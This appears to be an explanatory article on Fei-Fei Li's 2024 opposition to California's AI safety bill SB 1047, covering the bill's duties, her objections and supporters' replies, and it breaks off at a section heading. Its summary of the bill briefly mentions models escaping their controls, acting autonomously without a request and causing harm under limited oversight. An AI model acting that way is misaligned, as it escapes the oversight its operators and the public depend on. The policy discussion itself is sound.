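# Fei-Fei Li's 2024 opposition to California's AI safety bill SB 1047

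## The bill and Fei-Fei Li in the summer of 2024

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test for catastrophic risks and take precautions against them. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it on 7 February 2024. By early August, it had passed the Senate and was well advanced in the Assembly. On 6 August, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in Fortune that the bill would harm open-source developers, universities and small companies. The bill's supporters replied that she had misdescribed it, and some critics pointed to an investor in her new company. The legislature passed an amended version at the end of August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September and named Li to help lead the group that would advise on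 a replacement.

### Li's standing in Washington and Sacramento

Li became known for ImageNet, an enormous collection of labelled photographs that researchers used to train and compare object-recognition programs. A neural network won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin in 2012, and much of the field soon switched to the technique. According to the Computer History Museum's *Fei-Fei Li*, she directed Stanford's AI Lab, spent a sabbatical in 2017 and 2018 as a Google vice-president and chief scientist of AI at Google Cloud, and founded Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) in 2019.

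Journalists often call Li the "godmother of AI", a nickname that pairs her with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the "godfathers" of the field. Both men had endorsed SB 1047 in the press release that launched it, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Li's opposition made it harder to present the bill as something the field's most eminent scientists agreed on.

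In Washington, Li was known mainly for requesting public money for computing power. She and other AI experts met President Biden in San Francisco in June 2023. In an essay that Stanford HAI (2023) published afterwards, she and her colleague Rob Reich asked for a "moonshot" investment and a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing and data for academics. They called careful regulation crucial but warned that stifling innovation could hand the lead to another world power. That October, she told an audience at her institute that she knew of no university with more than 1,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models. Training ChatGPT took tens of thousands, so, as she put it in Stanford HAI's *Legislation Will Bolster Public Sector AI Research* (2023), "not a single university can train a ChatGPT model". In March 2024, she attended the State of the Union address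 as the guest of Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, to promote a bill that would fund the shared resource, ITPro Today reported.

Her ties to Newsom's office also predate the dispute. In September 2023, Newsom signed an executive order on generative AI that directed the state to form partnerships with HAI and a college at the University of California, Berkeley, to study the technology's effects on California, according to Route Fifty's *California looks to preserve its role as ‘global hub’ for generative AI* (2023). Li called the arrangement "a prestigious honor from the state of California" in Stanford HAI's announcement (2023).

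The partnership led to a summit in San Francisco on 29 May 2024, where Newsom moderated a conversation between Li and Jennifer Chayes, a Berkeley dean. Li said that talk of human extinction was more science fiction than reality, and that disinformation, bias and privacy were "much more real problems". She also criticised a pending bill that would regulate models by their size and computing power, because she feared it would hurt smaller developers while protecting large companies. Courthouse News' *California governor holds 'fireside chat' about AI* does not name the bill, but the description fits SB 1047, which the Senate had passed eight days earlier. If so, Newsom heard Li's main objection in person about ten weeks before Fortune printed it. He did not commit himself. He noted that some 20 AI bills were moving through the legislature and said "We don't want to screw this up", according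 to GovTech's *AI Summit*.

### What the bill covered

The AI models at issue consist largely of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data to change its behaviour. A company can keep the weights on its own machines and sell access to the model, or it can publish them. Anyone can download, run and alter a published model, and the company has no practical way to recall the copies. The precise term for such a model is "open-weight", though most people in the 2024 debate said "open source".

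SB 1047 applied only to "covered models". Under the 3 July print of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a model could qualify in two ways:

- Its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, at a computing cost above $100 million at average cloud prices.
- Someone made it by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

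In *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used roughly a tenth of the computing power specified in the bill's main test. The bill was therefore written for the next generation of models. From 2027 a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, could have changed the computing thresholds, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million figure.

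The bill defined a "developer" as whoever first trained a covered model, or fine-tuned one with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Someone who downloaded a covered model and fine-tuned it with less compute did not become a developer. The fine-tuned model was a "covered model derivative", a category that also included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. Several of the original developer's duties extended to derivatives, and much of the later argument about open-weight models was over how far those duties extended.

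The harms in view were very large ones. The California Legislature's text defined "critical harm" as any of the following, where a covered model or derivative caused or enabled it:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure for which a model gave precise instructions;
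- losses on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, where a person who did the same thing would have committed a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

Harm from information already available elsewhere did not count. Neither did the problems Li had called more real in May, unless they reached this scale. Wiener answered that complaint by saying that other bills before the legislature dealt with deepfakes and discrimination. "You can't do everything in one bill," he told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*.

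"Full shutdown" meant stopping a covered model's training, its operation, and the operation of all derivatives "controlled by a developer". Li and other critics called the required capability a "kill switch". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis prepared for an April hearing, also used that term for the requirement.

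### What a developer would have had to do

Under the California Legislature's July text, before training a model covered by the bill, a developer had to protect it against unauthorised access and tampering, build the capability to shut it down fully and promptly, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. Most of the scheme depended on that protocol. It had to identify specific tests, and the results that would give "reasonable assurance" that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to describe the testing in enough detail for outsiders to repeat it, and set out the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down. Developers would have chosen the tests and written the rules themselves, taking account of guidance from standards bodies. They would also have put senior staff in charge of enforcing the protocol and sent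 a copy to the Frontier Model Division.

After building the model, but before using or releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or enabling a critical harm. The developer then had to put reasonable safeguards in place and ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that investigators could trace the model's actions back to it. The bill forbade release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. A developer who released the model had 30 days to certify compliance to the state under penalty of perjury.

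Each year, the developer also had to review the protocol, re-examine its safeguards in general, and, for as long as the model stayed in use, file a new certification signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. From 1 January 2028, it had to hire an independent auditor annually as well.

The bill gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Safety incidents were defined as theft or escape of the model's weights, critical failure of the controls around the model, unauthorised use of it to cause critical harm, and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. Each counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

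The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules, with penalties tied to the cost of the computing power used in training. The bill also protected employees who reported violations or dangerous models. It required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

One part of the bill was close to what Li had been asking Washington for. It directed the state's Department of Technology to commission plans for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for research into safe AI and what the bill called "equitable innovation". Wiener's office said it would let startups, researchers and community groups take part in developing large models. The bill provided no money for CalCompute, and this part would have taken effect only if a later state budget funded it.

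### From February to August

Three organisations sponsored the bill, which in California means they backed it from outside the legislature and worked with its author. They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, linked to a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI; Economic Security California Action, which objected to a few companies dominating the AI market; and Encode Justice, a youth movement.

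Three Senate committees approved the bill with no votes against, and the full Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, as FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* records. Wiener had already changed the bill considerably. The March text set no minimum cost, and it also covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. By early June, the bill had the $100 million condition and no longer included the performance test.

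Amendments of 5 June were meant to reassure open-source developers, who feared that only a company that kept its model closed could guarantee a shutdown. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, the amendments exempted models that users obtained under a licence not granted on a discretionary basis, which covers most open-weight releases. The California Chamber of Commerce found the exemption insufficient and hard to interpret. On 20 June the Assembly replaced it with the simpler wording about derivatives that a developer controls.

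The 20 June amendments also removed an exemption for developers who could show in advance that a model would be harmless, so every developer of a covered model would have the full set of duties. The Chamber had called the exemption a catch-22, since nobody can test a model before training it. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that the timing was confusing, but they also thought it made little sense to exempt some very large models from a law based on the risks of such models. The committee's amendments also made the computing thresholds adjustable, partly because staff doubted that a developer could vouch for a model after other people had fine-tuned it heavily.

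The privacy committee had approved the bill by 8 votes to 0 on 18 June, and the Assembly Judiciary Committee followed by 9 to 1 on 2 July. Further amendments on 3 July narrowed the definition of critical harm, rewrote the enforcement provisions, and changed the outside audit from a certificate that developers would need before release to a yearly review. FastDemocracy lists no further version until 19 August, so the 3 July text was current when Li wrote. It is the right text to check her claims against, even though the version that reached Newsom differed from it in several respects.

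By then the argument had become bitter. Hinton, Bengio, the sponsors and a number of advocacy groups supported the bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (known as a16z), the startup incubator Y Combinator, much of the technology industry and its trade associations, and well-known researchers such as Andrew Ng and Meta's Yann LeCun opposed it. Goldman named Li among the opponents on 15 July, so her position was already public when she set it out in an article three weeks later.

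The bill still had to pass the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which weighs a bill's cost to the state and can block it, and then a vote of the full Assembly. The committee had set its hearing for 7 August, the day after Li's article appeared.

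## Li's case against the bill

Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm…*, called SB 1047 "well-meaning" but predicted that it would damage AI research and business across the country. She expected it to most hurt the public sector, academia and "little tech" (startups and other small firms), which were already at a disadvantage to the technology giants. Li made five objections in the article, which is under 800 words long and quotes no provision of the bill.

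### The five objections

Li first objected that if someone misused a model, the bill would hold both that person and the model's original developer liable. No developer can predict everything people will do with a model, and she thought this was especially true of "budding coders and entrepreneurs". As a result, she argued, developers would "pull back and act defensively". This argument is strongest for models that developers give away, because those developers gain little when strangers use the model well but would be liable when they misuse it. They therefore have a reason to be more cautious than the public would want.

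Li also objected to the bill's "kill switch", which she described as a requirement that every model over a certain threshold have a mechanism for shutting it down at any time. People who build on a downloaded model could lose their work if someone else disabled it, and Li argued that this possibility alone would make them "much more hesitant to write code and collaborate". She said the requirement would "devastate" the open-source community, which she credited with innovations in fields including medical imaging and satellite navigation.

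Li also called the bill a "death knell" for academic AI. She wrote that open-source development is important to companies but vital to academia, which "cannot advance without collaboration and access to model data". She gave the example of computer science students, who study open-weight models. A student with a copy of the weights can inspect them, alter them and repeat an experiment exactly, which is hard to do through a company's chat window. Li asked how universities could train the next generation of AI leaders without such access.

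Her fourth objection, which she introduced with the words "Most alarmingly", was that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes. Earlier in the article she had said that it failed to address "the very real issues it was authored to solve". That is a strange description of a bill that Wiener wrote to prevent catastrophes, leaving bias and deepfakes to other legislation. Li did not mention catastrophes, so she did not argue that they were unlikely or that the required testing would fail to prevent them. Readers who took them seriously would learn what harm she thought the bill might do, but not why its benefits were small. Her remark in May that talk of extinction was closer to science fiction may explain the omission.

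Her last objection was that the bill set an "arbitrary threshold" based on computing power and cost. Li accepted that academic models fell below it, but argued that they would rise above it if the country rebalanced investment between private and public AI, as she thought it should. Her own campaign for public computing power would, if it succeeded, bring universities under the bill sooner. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had made a related point to Goldman in July. He said that public bodies, philanthropies and coalitions of researchers might also train models large enough for the bill to cover, and that such models were essential to the scientific understanding of AI.

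The bill's supporters disputed much of this, above all her account of liability and of the shutdown rule.

### What the argument takes for granted

Li's objections about the kill switch and about universities both rest on the premise that open-weight models are a shared resource for research. This was largely true in the summer of 2024. Meta released Llama 3.1 in late July, and its largest version had 405 billion parameters (weights). Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* described it as by far the most powerful open-weight model yet, though a bit short of the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A university could study something close to the best available technology without paying to train it, but only because Meta had chosen to publish the weights.

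That dependence points to a stronger argument than the one Li made. She worried that people might avoid a model that somebody else could switch off. Universities arguably had more to fear from a company like Meta choosing not to publish its next model at all. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* makes this case. It says that although the bill would ban no existing open model, it would amount to a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open models near the frontier. It also says that open models have been essential to safety research and to interpretability, the study of how models work internally, so a bill meant to make AI safer could set back that research.

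In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the federal government not to restrict open-weight models for the time being, but to monitor them for emerging risks. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, cited this advice in a letter to Wiener. The advice supports Li's assumption that open models are worth protecting, but does not settle whether SB 1047 threatened them.

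Li also assumed that academia was already short of computing power, as she had been telling policymakers in Washington for more than a year. She therefore thought a rule written for the richest developers could do the most harm to researchers with the least money. By her account, no university that lost access to an open model could train its own, as a large company can.

Li also assumed that fear of liability changes the behaviour of people whom a law does not name. Few budding coders will ever spend $100 million on a training run. The bill could hurt them only if it applied to them directly, which its supporters denied, or if its effects spread. Brooks (2024) argued in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* that they would spread, because a bill aimed at the largest companies could suppress the release of open models and so cripple a wider ecosystem of independent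 researchers and small businesses. Brooks was head of public policy at Stability AI, which was known for its open image generator, so his employer had a stake in the outcome.

Kenneth Stanley, an AI researcher and former professor who had founded a startup, predicted that researchers might "feel unsafe trying out ideas" and that AI research would leave California. His comment appears in Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, a collection of criticism assembled by an opponent of the bill. Stanley, Brooks and Li were all making forecasts, and Li gave no example of a developer who had changed plans because of the bill. Chilling effects are plausible, and lawyers and economists take them seriously, but their size matters a lot and none of the three tried to estimate it.

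### What Li wanted instead

Li wrote that she was "not anti-AI governance" and called legislation "critical to the safe and effective advancement of AI". Her main proposal was public investment. She said she had urged President Biden over the previous year to adopt a "moonshot mentality" towards AI education, research and development. She also wanted policy that would "empower open-source development", set "uniform and well-reasoned rules" and build consumer confidence. She ended by offering to work with Wiener on new legislation.

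Li's proposals gave Wiener little to draft from, because she did not say what the uniform rules should require, what should replace the size threshold, or when a developer should be held responsible for misuse. Her call for public investment did not conflict with safety testing, since a state can do both. Li did not mention CalCompute, the public computing cluster that SB 1047 itself proposed.

Other defenders of open models engaged with the bill more closely than Li did. Two days after her article, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener with many of the same worries about open source. They supported the aim of responsible development and praised CalCompute, but said the bill had "significant room to be improved".

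### Her other statements, and Stanford's position

Li's public comments on the bill were consistent through 2024. At the San Francisco summit in May, she criticized size-based regulation, as she later did in the article. In a post on X, reproduced by Context Fund, she wrote that she was "deeply concerned" about SB 1047. She argued, much as she did in the article, that the bill was well intended but would not solve the problem it was meant to solve, and would "deeply harm" academic AI, little tech and the open-source community.

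In mid-September, while Newsom was deciding whether to sign, Li spoke at the Computer History Museum. She objected to hyperbole about existential harms because AI is a physical system that sits in data centres and is tied to human society. She also called for a healthy AI ecosystem that included academia, large and small technology companies and, in particular, public investment. The museum's account, *Fei-Fei Li Talks AI* (2024), does not mention SB 1047, so the talk is better evidence of the outlook behind her opposition than of any late push for a veto.

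Li seems to have been speaking for herself and not for HAI. Fortune's author note describes her only as a computer scientist whom many call the "Godmother of AI". Neither the note nor the article mentions Stanford, HAI or World Labs, the company she had co-founded, and the omission of World Labs drew criticism. Fortune also says that commentary pieces give only their authors' views. HAI does not appear to have adopted a formal position on the bill.

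The distinction was easy to miss because Li's authority came partly from the institute. To show that criticism also came from "civil society and the public sector", the Carnegie Endowment (2024) cited Li as an example and identified her as HAI's co-director.

Russell Wald, HAI's deputy director, also opposed the bill. In mid-August, after Wiener had amended it, Wald said he was still against it, calling the changes "more about optics than substance" in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). He thought they might appease a couple of leading AI companies but did little for universities and open-source developers. The newspaper reported this as Wald's own opposition, not the institute's. Still, with two of its leaders publicly against the bill and no statement to the contrary, an outsider could reasonably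 have concluded that HAI opposed it.

Wald, by then HAI's executive director, explained his position more fully after the veto. In The Stanford Daily's *Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill* (2024), he said that nobody should govern AI technology itself and that regulation should address its impact. He feared that laws against "speculative" dangers would prevent students from doing safety research. But he wanted lawmakers to consider mandatory incident reporting like that in aviation safety. SB 1047 also included a reporting duty, so he and Wiener were closer on this point than the dispute suggests, though Wald had in mind a broader system that would also help consumers report problems to companies.

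### Other academics against the bill

In the week of Li's article, researchers at the University of California published a statement against SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led a business coalition against the bill, publicised it alongside her article. According to CalChamber, the signatories were faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from seven of the university's campuses, including Berkeley, Los Angeles and San Diego, and postdoctoral researchers and students from Stanford and the University of Southern California. Context Fund counted 43 academics from California, 21 from elsewhere and six people from industry. The group was small and its members signed as individuals, so the statement does not show what most academics, or the university itself, thought of the bill.

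The signatories shared Li's fear that companies would stop releasing open models, which would harm research. They also called the bill's "near-term carve outs" for open-weight models insufficient. Unlike Li, they objected to the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting" and of attempts to assess models' capabilities, and said that the bill addressed "questionably real problems using scientifically unfounded methods". This challenged the core of the bill, because a developer's duties depended on tests that could show whether a model posed an unreasonable risk. If no such tests existed, even a rich and willing developer could not meaningfully comply.

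Ben Recht, a Berkeley professor of engineering and computer science, came closer to Li's concern for little tech. He said the bill would "empower people with more resources", which he attributed to weak antitrust enforcement, and warned that it would make powerful AI companies even more powerful. Li, however, did not mention competition law and wanted to help smaller players with public money and open models.

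Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist and co-founder of the Google Brain research team, argued in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* that the bill made the "fundamental mistake" of regulating AI technology instead of its applications. On this view, a model is a general tool, and the law should apply to what people do with it. Ng said he would instead support a ban on nonconsensual deepfake pornography, standard watermarks to identify AI-generated content, and more money for safety research, including red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

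Li's complaint about bias and deepfakes is similar to Ng's principle, but she never said that regulating models was wrong in itself. Her objections to the threshold and the kill switch would still allow a better-designed law about models, whereas Ng's principle rules out almost any such law. Ng had also spoken to Wiener, and he told Goldman in July that the senator "didn't say much" on their call and that the amendments had not addressed his concerns. He was still arguing against the bill in TIME's *The Problem With California’s AI Bill* (2024) on 29 August, as it cleared the legislature.

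Yann LeCun, a New York University professor and Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the people behind the bill, saying, "Policy makers should not listen to fringe AI doomers," in a remark that Context Fund also collected. Meta published the Llama models and would have had to comply if a future version crossed the threshold. Li avoided LeCun's tone. She questioned nobody's motives, and she called the bill well-meaning, which allowed politicians who worried about AI to oppose it without siding with those who found the worry absurd.

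## The supporters' case and who answered Li

The people who answered Li began with the catastrophes her article had left out. They feared that the next generation of models might help someone build a biological weapon or take down a power grid. The companies training those models had already promised to test for such dangers, and the bill's supporters wanted California to hold them to that promise.

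### Marcus's open letter

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded an AI company that Uber bought, wrote Li an open letter. He had known her for a long time and did not doubt her good faith, but he thought her article failed to convey what the bill required. Li had written that no developer can predict every use of a model. Marcus replied that the bill did not require developers to do so. He said it covered a short list of extreme harms and, even for those, required "reasonable safeguards" rather than a guarantee. He also disputed her account of the shutdown rule and of the bill's effect on small companies.

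Marcus was right about the omission, and Li's readers could easily have thought the bill made developers responsible for any misuse. But his reply does not fully answer her objection, because a developer would still have had to judge whether a stranger might use the model to attack a power grid. That is hard to predict, even though it is a narrower problem than the one Li described.

Marcus also complained that Li favoured governance in general but proposed nothing to address mass casualties, large cyberattacks or models that commit serious crimes on their own. "With no other serious proposal on offer", he supported SB 1047, though he said he would welcome discussion of alternatives. His challenge was fair because Li had not argued in her article that these dangers were remote. If she had, she would not have needed to offer an alternative.

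### Bengio's reply in Fortune

With help from Wiener's office, Bengio (2024) published his answer, *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, in Fortune on 15 August, nine days after Li's article. He expressed "enormous respect" for Li's scientific work and called the bill a "light touch and measured first step".

He wanted to turn voluntary promises into legal duties partly because a company that spends time and money on safety can lose ground to a rival that does not. A law that binds both removes that disadvantage. He had told TIME a week earlier that companies would not solve these risks on their own while "locked in their race for market share". He thought a state had to act because Congress was gridlocked and federal agencies were constrained, and he noted that California had led the country before on green energy and consumer privacy.

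Bengio wrote that "we cannot let corporations grade their own homework", yet he praised the bill for relying on self-assessment. Under the July text, a company would still have designed its own safety tests, but it would also have faced outside audits and possible lawsuits. Those measures would have made companies more accountable than a promise does, but much less than an independent safety test would.

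Bengio had already signed a fuller case for the bill on 7 August, the day after Li's article, in a letter to Newsom and the legislature's leaders that did not mention her. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation". They admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but saw a real possibility that some would emerge within years, not decades. They added that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not object to being held accountable for them. This argument is weak, because a company would have to pay for tests, audits and certifications whether or not the danger was real.

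Wiener offered more specific evidence in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024), an 11 August letter to Representative Lofgren. He pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their models. He also quoted an expert who had tested one model intensively and thought such tools had gone from worthless to "quite good" within a year. Lofgren had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Both could be right, since she was describing past harm and he was describing growing capabilities. A legislature that waits for evidence of actual harm will act only after a catastrophe, which is a good reason to take evidence about capabilities seriously.

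### The comparison with drugs, aircraft and cars

Marcus and Bengio pointed out that governments require safety testing in other industries, and that few people regard this as an attack on innovation. Marcus mentioned pharmaceuticals, aviation and cars, and Bengio added food, electrical appliances and building codes. Bengio and colleagues cited Boeing as a warning of what happens when regulators let a manufacturer police itself. They also wrote that AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe faced fewer regulations than "sandwich shops or hairdressers", a line Marcus repeated to Li.

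Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had told Wiener in a letter of 2 August that federal law already made it a crime to create biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. But those laws punish the attacker afterwards, while product-safety rules apply to the manufacturer beforehand. Acting beforehand matters more when the damage would be enormous and the attacker might be impossible to catch or indifferent to prison.

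Such rules work best when engineers and regulators already know a good deal about the product. A drug company tests a drug for a stated condition, in trials designed to standards that regulators accept. Aircraft engineers know many of the ways a wing can fail and how much load it must bear. A carmaker can crash a car into a barrier and compare the result with a published standard. A general-purpose AI model, by contrast, has no single intended use, and users often discover abilities that its developer missed. A model that refuses to help with a weapon when tested in the laboratory may help after someone fine-tunes it.

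Opponents concentrated on this difference. Lofgren, writing for the House Science Committee Democrats, said that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that developers lacked standardised evaluations to confirm whether a system could cause a critical harm. On 19 August, after the legislature had amended the bill, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote that researchers still disagreed about the field's scope and definitions. They preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons. Andreessen Horowitz said that auditors and the companies they audited would struggle without standard metrics, and that regulation of the technology industry normally begins when a product reaches consumers. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) said that no amendment could fix a bill that regulated "model development instead of misuse".

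Wiener had addressed some of this in Frazier, Wiener and Patja's *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (2024), a podcast interview released the day before Li's article. He said the bill required reasonable assurance, not proof that a model was harmless, and that the large companies were already running tests. He also saw no need to choose between regulating models and regulating their uses, and said some people who wanted the state to regulate uses were opposing bills that did so.

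Kevin Frazier, the law professor interviewing Wiener, then raised the harder case of a bad actor abroad who had modified an open model as capable as Llama 3.1, and asked how the model's developer could give reasonable assurance about that. Wiener said he was not a technologist, mentioned red teaming, and suggested asking an expert. Few legislators could have answered better, but a developer would have needed an answer before releasing the model.

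About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were more confident. In September, they signed a statement calling it "feasible and appropriate" to test whether the most powerful models could cause severe harm, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The statement is good evidence that developers could look for dangerous abilities, but weaker evidence that they could measure the risk that remained after safeguards, which the bill also required them to judge.

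Wiener told Lofgren that if legislators waited for standards to become completely clear, they would never pass anything. The history of drug regulation partly supports him. In 1938 Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe, but it did not require well-controlled trials of whether they worked until 1962. The comparison might even justify a stricter bill, since regulators can keep an unproven drug off the market, while SB 1047 did not require developers to get the state's approval. It is a good argument for making companies test early and publish or report what they find, but a less convincing one for penalising a company that misjudges results nobody yet knows how to interpret.

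### What the companies had already promised

The supporters' other main argument was that the bill required little beyond what the largest companies had already accepted. In July 2023, seven of them, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they agreed to internal and external red teaming for misuse, societal risks and national security dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any yet released. Leading companies made further safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

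The 2023 document anticipated legislation. The companies intended their promises to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" took effect. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff who managed AI policy, called the commitments "a bridge to where we need to go", as quoted in KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

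Wiener (2024) warned in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that voluntary commitments could change when a company got new leaders or came under competitive pressure. A law could fill that gap. His argument is strong against any company that had promised to test its models and then described testing as impossible.

But Wiener went too far when he told Frazier that the bill did "nothing more" than ask companies to keep their word. They had promised to carry out red teaming, and the testing may have been familiar to them, but the bill would also have required them to build a shutdown capability and certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and would have let the attorney general sue them. When the Assembly passed the bill, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by his office, described it as a "light touch" measure that codified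 existing commitments, and also quoted Hinton on the need for "legislation with real teeth".

That difference helps explain why Google, Meta and OpenAI could all make voluntary commitments and still oppose the bill. Ian Krietzberg, who edited the newsletter The Deep View, was less charitable. In *Ok Dr. Li, it’s time to talk about California SB 1047*, he said that AI companies had spent months warning of terrible dangers and now did not want responsibility for them. He concluded that none of Li's arguments held up, although he called the University of California academics' criticism of risk forecasting legitimate. He also wrote incorrectly that a model would be covered if it met either the computing threshold or the cost threshold, when the bill's main test required both.

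The argument from the large companies' existing promises does not address Li's main worry, which was that universities and startups would suffer from the way larger developers reacted to the law. Universities and startups had made no such promises.

### Wiener and the offer to collaborate

Wiener does not appear to have answered Li by name in public, and there is no public record of him accepting or declining her offer to work together on legislation. They may have spoken privately. On 26 August, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) quoted Li's criticism and Wiener's defence of the bill, but reported no reply from him to her.

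His letter to Lofgren comes closest to a reply to Li, because Lofgren had raised many of the same objections. He answered the complaint that SB 1047 ignored existing harms by repeating that other bills dealt with them, and this time he listed nine. One would have required impact assessments for automated decision tools, another would have made large platforms block or label deceptive election content, and a third would have required AI companies to provide tools for detecting AI-generated material. None of the nine was law yet, but the list is a good answer to Li's complaint about bias and deepfakes, because she had judged SB 1047 as though it were the state's entire AI policy.

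Wiener said repeatedly that he was willing to discuss the bill. In July, he complained that neither Y Combinator nor Andreessen Horowitz had sent him a detailed proposal, and he told Frazier that Anthropic and GitHub had engaged in good faith. Unlike the suggestions he was asking for, Li's offer included no amendments, and it came less than four weeks before the legislative session ended, although Wiener had published an outline of the bill the previous September. Accepting it would probably have meant dropping SB 1047 and starting again.

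In September 2025, after the veto, Senator Scott Wiener's office said in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that his next AI safety bill, SB 53, drew on the recommendations of the working group that Li helped lead.

### Encode Justice's letter to House Democrats

Encode Justice, the youth movement that co-sponsored the bill, answered arguments like Li's after members of Congress adopted them. Eight House Democrats from California urged Newsom on 15 August to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, also opposed it in a statement that referred readers to Li, The Voice of San Francisco reported. The following week, Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, wrote to all nine. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi accused them of echoing industry talking points and told them that if they disliked state laws on AI, Congress could pass a federal law to override them.

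Gandhi agreed that the science of AI safety was still developing, but thought this made the bill more necessary because it would give companies a reason to improve their tests. He also disputed the claim that the bill would force developers to follow federal testing guidance that did not exist. He said the bill imposed no such requirement, and he was right, since its July text only told developers to take such guidance into account. When he said that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published guidance in July, he overstated his case, because Wiener had acknowledged to Lofgren that the document was a draft.

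Gandhi conceded that SB 1047 did not address deepfakes or misinformation, and said his organisation was also working on immediate harms. He called for a "both/and" approach, which is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks lawmakers must choose between present and future dangers.

He was less persuasive when he told the lawmakers to listen first to the experts who had laid the foundations of the field, meaning Bengio and Hinton, because Li and LeCun had helped lay those foundations too. Academics as a whole did not favour either side. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the sponsors' count of more than 70 academic researchers in favour of the bill, which is close to the number of academics who signed the University of California statement against it.

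### Common ground with Li

Bengio wrote that, "like Dr. Li", he would prefer strong federal rules. Li's article had asked for "uniform" rules without saying who should make them, so Bengio was partly inferring her view. Wiener told Frazier that AI should "absolutely" be a federal matter, but did not expect Congress to act.

The supporters also agreed that public research needed money. Bengio endorsed Li's call for a moonshot, provided it came with rigorous safety protocols. Gandhi said CalCompute was meant to give open-source developers and academic researchers the computing power they needed.

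The bill's supporters agreed with Li only in part about open models. Wiener said such models let clever people "look under the hood" and make them better and safer. Lawrence Lessig, who signed the professors' letter, had founded Creative Commons, which provides licences for sharing creative work freely. Bengio described himself as a lifelong supporter of open source, but not in all circumstances. He said people were using one open model on a massive scale to generate child pornography, in breach of its terms of use, and that nobody could now recall it. He wanted a democratic process to decide how much risk was acceptable from much more capable models, even if this meant that companies could not release some of them. Li's article discussed how such restrictions would harm researchers, but did not consider how they might benefit the public.

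## Whether the shutdown rule reached open-source models

Li's most disputed claim was that someone might shut down or delete a model that other people had downloaded and built on. SB 1047 required developers to be capable of a "full shutdown" before they began training a model, so whether the bill allowed this depended mainly on how it defined that term. The definition kept changing. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of the bill between its introduction in February and the enrolled text of 3 September, which went to Newsom.

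### The changing definition

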